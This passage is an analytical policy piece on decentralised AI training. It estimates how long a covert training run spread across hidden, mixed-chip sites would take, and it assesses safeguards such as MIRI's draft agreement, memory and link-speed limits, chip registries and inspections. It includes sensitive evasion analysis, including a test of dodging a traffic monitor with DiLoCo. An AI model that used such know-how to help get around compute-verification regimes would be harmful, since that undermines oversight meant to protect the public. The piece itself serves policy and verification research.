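According to Douillard's announcement, the system was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. The baseline is ordinary synchronous training over the same links, with a full exchange of gradients at every step. If all eight replicas take part in a ring all-reduce with two-byte numbers, each sends 42 GB per step, which takes 67 seconds at 5 Gbit/s and nearly three minutes at 2 Gbit/s. Decoupled DiLoCo sends a twenty-fourth as much data per step.

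Douillard, Rush and colleagues put the slowdown from running synchronous training this way at more than 10 to 20 times, but call the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large run would arrange enough bandwidth in advance. Nvidia's synchronous run across two sites lost only about 4% of its speed, so a company that can buy fast links would gain far less than twentyfold from Decoupled DiLoCo. The comparison is more relevant to someone limited to ordinary connections.

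Decoupled DiLoCo needs little bandwidth, even for larger models. In Google's simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps, ordinary training needs 198 Gbit/s to keep the chips at eight data centres busy 95% of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 Gbit/s, or 0.84 Gbit/s if it sends 4-bit numbers. In a test with simulated failures, 4-bit numbers raised the loss by 0.09% and 2-bit numbers raised it by 32%.

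For 100 billion parameters and twenty sites, each site would have to send about 4 GB per step in 4-bit numbers. With 10-second steps, that requires a link of about 3 Gbit/s. Streaming DiLoCo with H = 100 could use a link about a quarter as fast, because it exchanges each fragment about a quarter as often.

### More sites, older chips and larger models

Google tested mixed chips with one model and distant regions with another. It reported no test of both at once, though training on a stock of mixed chips scattered across sites would require both.

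Twenty hidden sites would need twenty replicas, unless some of them shared one. Google's tests stopped at 16 replicas. Without failures, going from 8 replicas to 16 left the 2-billion-parameter model's text score almost unchanged but lowered its image score from 37.6 to 33.6. Douillard, Rush and colleagues expect larger models and more training data to reduce this loss, and the earlier scaling tests support them. But the operator of a hidden network might want more than twenty sites, since smaller sites are easier to conceal, and each would still need enough memory for a full replica.

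More sites would also make very unequal replicas more likely. Two sites with different chips can still work together reasonably well, because the operator has only one ratio of speeds to deal with. With twenty sites and several generations of chips, the slowest replicas could be several times slower than the fastest. Google's 18% gap doesn't show how many of the slowest replicas' updates would arrive in time, or how much the late ones would hurt. An operator might do better to leave the oldest chips out of pretraining and use them to generate answers for reinforcement learning, where a slow machine just produces fewer answers.

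The models were also far smaller than those an agreement would be meant to stop. Training Google's 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, half as much as INTELLECT-1 and about 1/3,300 of 10^26 FLOP. The 12-billion-parameter model in the multi-region run was about 3% the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

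## Estimates since 2025 of how long a scattered covert stock would take

Nobody has yet trained a leading model on mixed chips at scattered sites. An estimate of how long it would take has to combine separate tests, each of which covers part of the problem. The losses multiply, so with utilisation held at 40%,

duration = (one-cluster duration) / (balance × goodput × statistical efficiency)

Balance is the share of the chips' combined speed that remains when fast chips have to wait for slow ones. Goodput here accounts for time lost to slow links as well as to restarts, and statistical efficiency is, as before, how much the model learns per operation. The baseline is a run of 10^26 FLOP on 20,000 H100-equivalents in one cluster. All three factors equal 1 in that case, and the run takes 146 days.

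### A few large sites or many small ones

| | A few large sites | Many small sites |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Goodput | 1 | 1 |
| Statistical efficiency | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Duration | 162 days | 385 days |

The balance of 0.95 is the top of the 80–95% range that planning software has achieved with mixed chips on fast links. It is a guess for scattered sites, because the slowest replicas in Google's test of mixed chips with Decoupled DiLoCo were only 18% slower than the fastest. With a balance of 0.8, the two cases would take 192 and 457 days.

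A goodput of 1 is close to the 98–99% in Google's simulations with 150,000 chips. Goodput was lower in Meta's real runs, at more than 90% for Llama 3.1 405B and above 85% for pre-training on its newer Prometheus cluster. At 90% goodput, the two cases would take 180 and 427 days, and at 85%, 190 and 452 days.

The statistical efficiency of 0.95 is based on the DiLoCo scaling laws, under which training a 10-billion-parameter model with four replicas takes about 6% more compute than a synchronous run. The 0.4 figure is an extrapolation that no experiment directly supports, and it accounts for most of the difference between the two cases.

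Assuming a constant 40% utilisation is also generous to the operator of a hidden network. The chips that trained Covenant-72B, the largest of the internet runs described above, ran at roughly a quarter of their rated speed. At 25% utilisation, training would take 259 and 615 days in the two cases.

The factors also affect each other. Decoupled DiLoCo avoids waiting by merging updates without the slowest replicas, so a large difference in chip speed would lower its statistical efficiency instead of its balance. Combining the best balance from one study with the best statistical efficiency from another can therefore give a pair of values that no system has achieved together.

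### Rahman's efficiency model

The most detailed estimate of statistical efficiency comes from Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Rahman's simulator multiplies four factors, each between 0 and 1:

efficiency = interval × compression × replicas × pipeline

The interval factor accounts for the drift between exchanges. It equals 1 − α × log₁₀(H), where H is the interval in steps and α gets smaller as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so an interval of 50 steps gives a factor of about 0.91. An interval ten times as long would lower the factor by only another 5 percentage points.

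The compression factor is 0.99, which assumes that sites can shrink their updates about 150-fold with almost no harm, as Covenant-72B seemed to do.

The replica factor matters most in nearly all the runs that Rahman models, and ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15. Replicas that train on different data can settle into different solutions, and the average of two good solutions may be a poor one. Rahman compares this to two walkers who descend into parallel valleys, where the point halfway between them may be on the hill. Rahman assumes that this affects larger models less, in line with the scaling laws.

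The pipeline factor applies only when several sites share one replica, and accounts for errors from compressing activations. Under Rahman's cautious assumptions, a pipeline with eight stages has a factor of about 0.56, or a loss of 7–8% at each boundary.

Epoch AI provides a second set of figures, in which the compute needed is multiplied by 1.5 for eight replicas and by six for 10,000. This implies that the compute rises by about 14% each time the number of replicas doubles. The table applies both sets of figures to the same 20,000 H100-equivalents, with a balance of 0.95, a goodput of 1 and one replica per site.

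| Sites | Efficiency, Rahman | Duration | Efficiency, Epoch AI | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 193 days | 0.87 | 176 days |
| 7 | 0.60 | 258 days | 0.68 | 225 days |
| 34 | 0.37 | 416 days | 0.50 | 306 days |
| 101 | 0.26 | 596 days | 0.41 | 378 days |
| 625 | 0.15 | 1,009 days | 0.28 | 540 days |

Rahman's and Epoch AI's estimates are fairly close for a handful of sites but differ almost twofold at 625. An efficiency of 0.4, the figure used in the case with many small sites, corresponds to about 30 sites in Rahman's model and about 110 in Epoch AI's estimates. The durations in Rahman's column are rough because efficiency also depends on the size of the AI model being trained and on the links between sites, which Rahman assumes are no faster than a household connection.

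Rahman's model gives a higher efficiency, 0.39 to 0.42, for thousands of sites that work in pipelined groups, probably because those replicas exchange updates every 3 steps, while most of the others do so about every 19. The pipelined case is also the least certain part of the model. With the cautious values for compressed activations, the useful compute from 2,000 sites falls by about half.

### When small sites force a small model

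These durations apply only if every site has enough memory to hold the model the developer wants to train. A small site may not, so Rahman adds a separate penalty for training a model that is too small.

Any given amount of compute has a best balance between the size of the model and the amount of training text. A common rule, from a 2022 DeepMind study of a model called Chinchilla, is about 20 tokens per parameter. By this rule, a run of 10^26 FLOP should train a model with about 910 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. If the sites can hold only 91 billion parameters, the same compute could train the smaller model on 183 trillion tokens, or about 2,000 per parameter. Such a model, which researchers call overtrained, would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

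Rahman's quality factor measures the waste. A factor of 0.5 means that a well-proportioned run could produce an equally good model with half the compute. The factor is 0.98 in the two-site case, 0.63 with 34 sites and 0.32 with 625. In the 625-site case, multiplying the factor by the efficiency of 0.15 leaves about a twentieth of the original compute.

Training for longer does little to solve this problem, because it overtrains the model further. In two of Rahman's cases, the sites train a model with 160 billion parameters. One case has twice as much compute as the other after the efficiency losses, but only about 22% more once the quality factor is included. The estimate of 385 days therefore applies only if each site, or each group of sites sharing a replica, can hold a model of the right size.

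The developer may also lack enough training text. In Rahman's 10^26 FLOP scenario, the model has 180 billion parameters and would need more than 90 trillion tokens, about six times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. Rahman assumes that the cheating developer has enough text without repeating any, and acknowledges that this assumption works in the developer's favour.

Many developers overtrain their models on purpose because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Rahman therefore considers the quality factor too harsh when the overtraining is modest. That seems right for a model trained on a few times the ideal amount of text, but the argument is weak for one trained on fifty times the ideal amount.

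### How far the model goes beyond the experiments

Rahman fitted the main factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. The estimates extrapolate from those results to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many replicas.

Rahman replies that the simulator usually assumes worse performance outside the tested range. Covenant-72B, which came out after the first version of the simulator, also did better than expected. It compressed its updates 146-fold, while the simulator had assumed 16-fold, and its chips rarely had to wait. Rahman concludes that scattered sites could pass the legal thresholds even if the exact figures are wrong, but accepts that the figures are very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

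The reply is convincing for small numbers of sites. Rahman's model gives two sites an efficiency of 0.80, whereas Charles and colleagues found no penalty for two replicas once models had at least 2.4 billion parameters. But Covenant-72B provides little evidence about the replica factor, the largest source of loss in the estimates, because it had at most 20 replicas in a round and no single-cluster run for comparison. It mainly supports the assumptions about compression and waiting time.

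The quality factor has a similar weakness. It relies on a formula fitted to models with up to 280 billion parameters and about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and Rahman notes that the formula could err in either direction at larger scales.

The simulator also assumes that all sites finish their work at the same time. Rahman argues that a run could handle late sites by updating the model once most sites have reported. That works for occasional delays but not for sites whose chips are always slower. Each simulated run uses a single type of chip, so an estimate for a mixed stock would also need to include the balance factor.

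The estimates for up to about ten sites are therefore reasonably reliable and perhaps a little pessimistic. The estimates for hundreds of sites could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### How long a run can usefully last

A slow run can become pointless if a later one would overtake it. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 / (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing per dollar, the efficiency of training methods, and spending. Rahman puts current growth at 1.37-fold, 3-fold and 3.5-fold a year. As continuous rates these are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, so T is about four and a half months. Even the 146-day baseline is slightly longer.

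If an international agreement slowed the three rates to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, T would rise to 740 days, and a run of 385 days would make sense. By slowing everyone else down, the agreement would make slow, scattered training more worthwhile for a cheat. That is a reason to judge safeguards by whether they push a run well past two years, not just past a few months.

### Whether scattered chips defeat compute rules

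In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan say it is unclear whether low-communication methods can keep up with leading models. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead because they can adopt any useful new method. In their view, these methods change how developers can use chips but don't reduce the number they need, so export controls still matter. They also worry about "compute structuring", in which a developer splits one large run into smaller jobs to stay below a reporting threshold.

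They wrote in July 2025, before Covenant-72B and Decoupled DiLoCo. Those runs resolved some of their doubts about slow links, but not their doubt about keeping up, since Covenant-72B used less than a hundredth of GPT-5's compute.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of AI chips, go further in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They call the fears overstated because only about a dozen companies own enough computing for a leading model, even across several sites, and a government can track what those companies buy. They also argue that linking small sites would require huge, visible fibre projects. Google's 2026 run over ordinary connections of 2–5 Gbit/s has weakened the argument about fibre, but not the one about ownership.

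Heim also co-wrote the report by Baker and colleagues, which treats scattered chips as a serious risk. The two positions are compatible because the article is mostly about companies under their own government's supervision, while the report is about states that are determined to cheat. The report defines a large cluster as one with the computing power of thousands of high-end chips under one owner's control, even if they are in many different places, so a state can't avoid the rules just by dividing its chips between buildings.

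The report proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need little new technology, so they could start soonest. The first three need years of research, and inspectors can't install devices on chips they haven't found.

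Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that scattered training would work well enough for a government willing to pay for it. They suggested that splitting a run between 20 sites might cost 30% more, which a state could easily afford. If the extra 30% were time, a 146-day run would take 190 days. The 30% figure now looks too low, since Epoch AI's estimates imply that 20 replicas would need 80% more compute. But a state could probably afford that too, so their conclusion still holds. They recommend tracking the chips, because inspectors may not find every data centre.

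Others think that distributed training undermines the whole approach. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (2025) that it breaks some of the assumptions behind AI policy, because developers can train on many separate pools of chips instead of one. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, attributes the strongest version of this view to a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control over all networked computers, which is unrealistic. Ansari doesn't go that far, but warns that if distributed training keeps improving, governments could lose the ability within a decade to detect leading training runs.

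Scattered chips work less well than a cluster, which weakens Mueller's argument. By the estimates above, a hundred sites would need roughly two and a half to four times as much computing for the same result, and they would still need fast AI chips with plenty of memory. Rules can therefore target a much narrower group of machines than "all networked computers". However, better training methods could reduce the compute a dangerous model needs, and inspectors would then have to find smaller stocks of chips.

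### Limits on cluster size and memory

MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Owners would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it.

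The cap works well against a single hidden cluster. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, five years for 10^24 and 500 years for 10^26. Scher and colleagues reason that limiting the speed of unmonitored clusters makes an illegal training run too slow to be feasible.

It is less clear that the cap would stop many clusters from working together. The draft already forbids this by counting chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they work on the same task over a network. But it is difficult to prove that small, separate clusters are cooperating.

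Even if undetected, training on a scattered stock would take much longer. A stock of 20,000 H100-equivalents would have to be split across at least 1,250 sites. By Epoch AI's estimates, that many replicas need about four times the normal compute, so the 146-day run would take about 620 days with a balance of 0.95, before any penalty for a small model. Runs just above the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP need only a hundredth of the computing and therefore far fewer sites, so the cap gives less protection against them.

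In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* acknowledged that the original draft had not dealt with this threat well enough. The draft had defined clusters only by their speed, so a site using chips with a lot of memory for their speed could stay under the cap and still hold a fairly large model. MIRI therefore added a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the total for 16 H100s.

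Rahman estimates that the memory limit cuts the largest model that fits on one unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. Training a model of that size at the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter takes almost exactly 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft bans training. A much larger run would require overtraining the model or splitting it between sites.

MIRI says the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's paper, published a month later, also estimates five times as many sites but puts the extra cost at about 50% for a model of 10^25 FLOP. The number of sites affects the duration more than the extra cost does. By Epoch AI's estimates, training with five times as many replicas would need about 37% more compute, so the 385-day run would take about 526 days on the same chips.

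The limit would affect few ordinary users, because research workstations, single servers with eight H100s and graphics machines in film studios all have less memory than it allows. Rahman claims that it would make cheating slower, more expensive and easier to detect, not impossible.

### Limits on link speed

Slow links lengthen a scattered run mainly because replicas have to exchange updates less often. In Rahman's comparison of runs with the same useful compute, efficiency falls from 0.82 at 1 Gbit/s to 0.37 at 100 Mbit/s and 0.15 at 30 Mbit/s, partly because the runs on slower links also have more replicas. At those efficiencies and a balance of 0.95, the baseline run would take 189, 416 and 1,030 days.

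Governments can't easily use this against hidden sites, though. Limiting everyone's internet speed would be an extreme burden on the public, and Rahman doubts it would stop a state. Link limits are more useful in declared data centres, where they can prevent chips meant to serve users from joining a training run.

Running a finished model takes much less communication than training one. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a group of 128 H100s running Llama 3.1 405B needs to receive about 85 kilobytes of text per second. For ordinary training, the same group needs 131 GB per second, about 1.5 million times as much.

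Low-communication training narrows this gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that groups could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which reduces the required bandwidth to about 13 megabytes per second. They therefore suggest a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second. At that limit, training would take about 105 times as long, so the 146-day run would take 42 years.

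Splitting the model into a pipeline wouldn't avoid the limit. Scher and Thiergart estimate that even if the groups compressed their activations 100-fold, the groups could process only about 1,250 tokens per second, compared with 2.6 million in Meta's original run.

The limit needs exceptions, because just loading the model at 1 megabit per second would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing a fast transfer every 48 hours or so. If someone misused those transfers to synchronise a training run like Llama's, the replicas would have to train separately for about 28,000 steps between synchronisations, compared with 50 to 1,000 in most experiments.

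For *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026), Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small prototype under MIRI's supervision. They connected two machines, each with two A100s, and measured the traffic between them. Ordinary training used 2–3 GB per second, while answering questions with a language model used about 10 kilobytes. Image generation had the highest peaks of the permitted uses, at about 700 kilobytes per second, so they set the limit at 1 megabyte per second.

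They then tried to avoid triggering the alarm by using DiLoCo with 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still reached 150–200 megabytes per second and set it off.

A cheat could accept the limit and train for longer. Sarbakysh and Moskvin answer that a reasonable limit would slow training prohibitively, for example by 100 times. Scher and Thiergart's limit would do that, but the prototype's limit is eight times looser. By the same calculation, it would slow training about 13-fold, and the baseline run would take a little over five years. That is still too long to be useful, but a further tenfold improvement in compression would cut it to about 190 days. Whoever sets the limit would have to tighten it as training methods improve.

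A more basic weakness is that the prototype is software on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could falsify the readings. Four GPUs are also too few to represent a data centre well. Most importantly, Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test reinforcement learning, which tolerates slow links. Link limits could therefore stop a data centre from joining a secret pretraining run but still let it generate answers for secret reinforcement learning.

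A version built into the hardware would be harder to cheat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two designs. One groups chips into fixed pods with fast links inside and very slow ones outside. The other sets an adjustable cap on how many chips can connect, or how fast, depending on what the owner has permission to do. Ansari expects network limits outside the chip to be possible fairly soon but considers limits on the chip itself speculative. Neither kind of limit would affect chips already hidden.

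### Registering the chips

Unlike the other safeguards, registration reduces the number of hidden chips but doesn't slow the ones that remain. If inspectors found three-quarters of the 20,000 H100-equivalents, the 385-day run would take more than four years on the remaining 5,000, or somewhat less if the operator now had fewer sites.

The inefficiency of scattered training makes a registry more effective. To finish in 146 days at a combined efficiency of 0.38, an operator would have to keep about 52,600 H100-equivalents off the registry instead of 20,000.

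Under the draft agreement, countries would have 120 days to find their clusters, move them to declared facilities and submit a list, which they would update at least every 90 days. They would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction.

Scher and colleagues insist on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones. The danger depends on how many unmonitored chips there are, not on their share of the total, so existing chips matter even though new ones will soon make up most of the world's computing power. Mixed-chip training strengthens this argument because, as Rahman points out, a developer could add older, unregistered chips to newer, registered ones and exceed a compute threshold without the regulator noticing. A registry that covered only recent chip models would miss this. The draft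 avoids the problem by counting all chips in H100-equivalents.

Future chips could make registration easier to check. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from several computers at known locations, because the delay in each reply limits how far away the chip can be. It could also need a licence that expires unless the authorities renew it. Current chips mostly lack these features, and adding them will be slow. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware to count a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough chips. Until then, registration depends on sales records, inspections and people who report what they know.

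### What more sites and longer runs give inspectors

Safeguards that slow a run down or force it onto more sites also make it easier to discover. Suppose each site has a 0.25% chance of discovery per month, independently of the others. Inspectors would then have about a 5% chance of finding at least one of four sites running for 162 days, and a 96% chance of finding at least one of a hundred sites running for 385 days. The example exaggerates the difference, because small sites are harder to spot than large ones, but they would have to be about sixty times harder to find to eliminate the difference.

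Every extra site also needs people to install and maintain the machines, and any of them might report it. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices. The US Senate has passed a bill that would reward people who report illegal chip exports, and Rahman suggests a similar scheme for secret training runs. Such rewards are less likely to reach people working for a foreign government.

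Rahman rates the main safeguards as follows.

| Safeguard | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |

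These ratings are Rahman's judgement, not test results. None of the safeguards scores "high" against a state, so Rahman's case for an enforceable agreement depends on using several together. For example, the memory limit forces a cheat to use more sites, which gives whistleblowers and inspectors more chances to detect the cheating.

Finding one site wouldn't necessarily end the run. With a method like Decoupled DiLoCo, a network that lost one of a hundred equal sites would lose only about 1% of its computing power. Rahman therefore advises inspectors to coordinate visits to all suspected sites. The first site found may still be the most valuable, because its records, equipment and staff could lead inspectors to the others.
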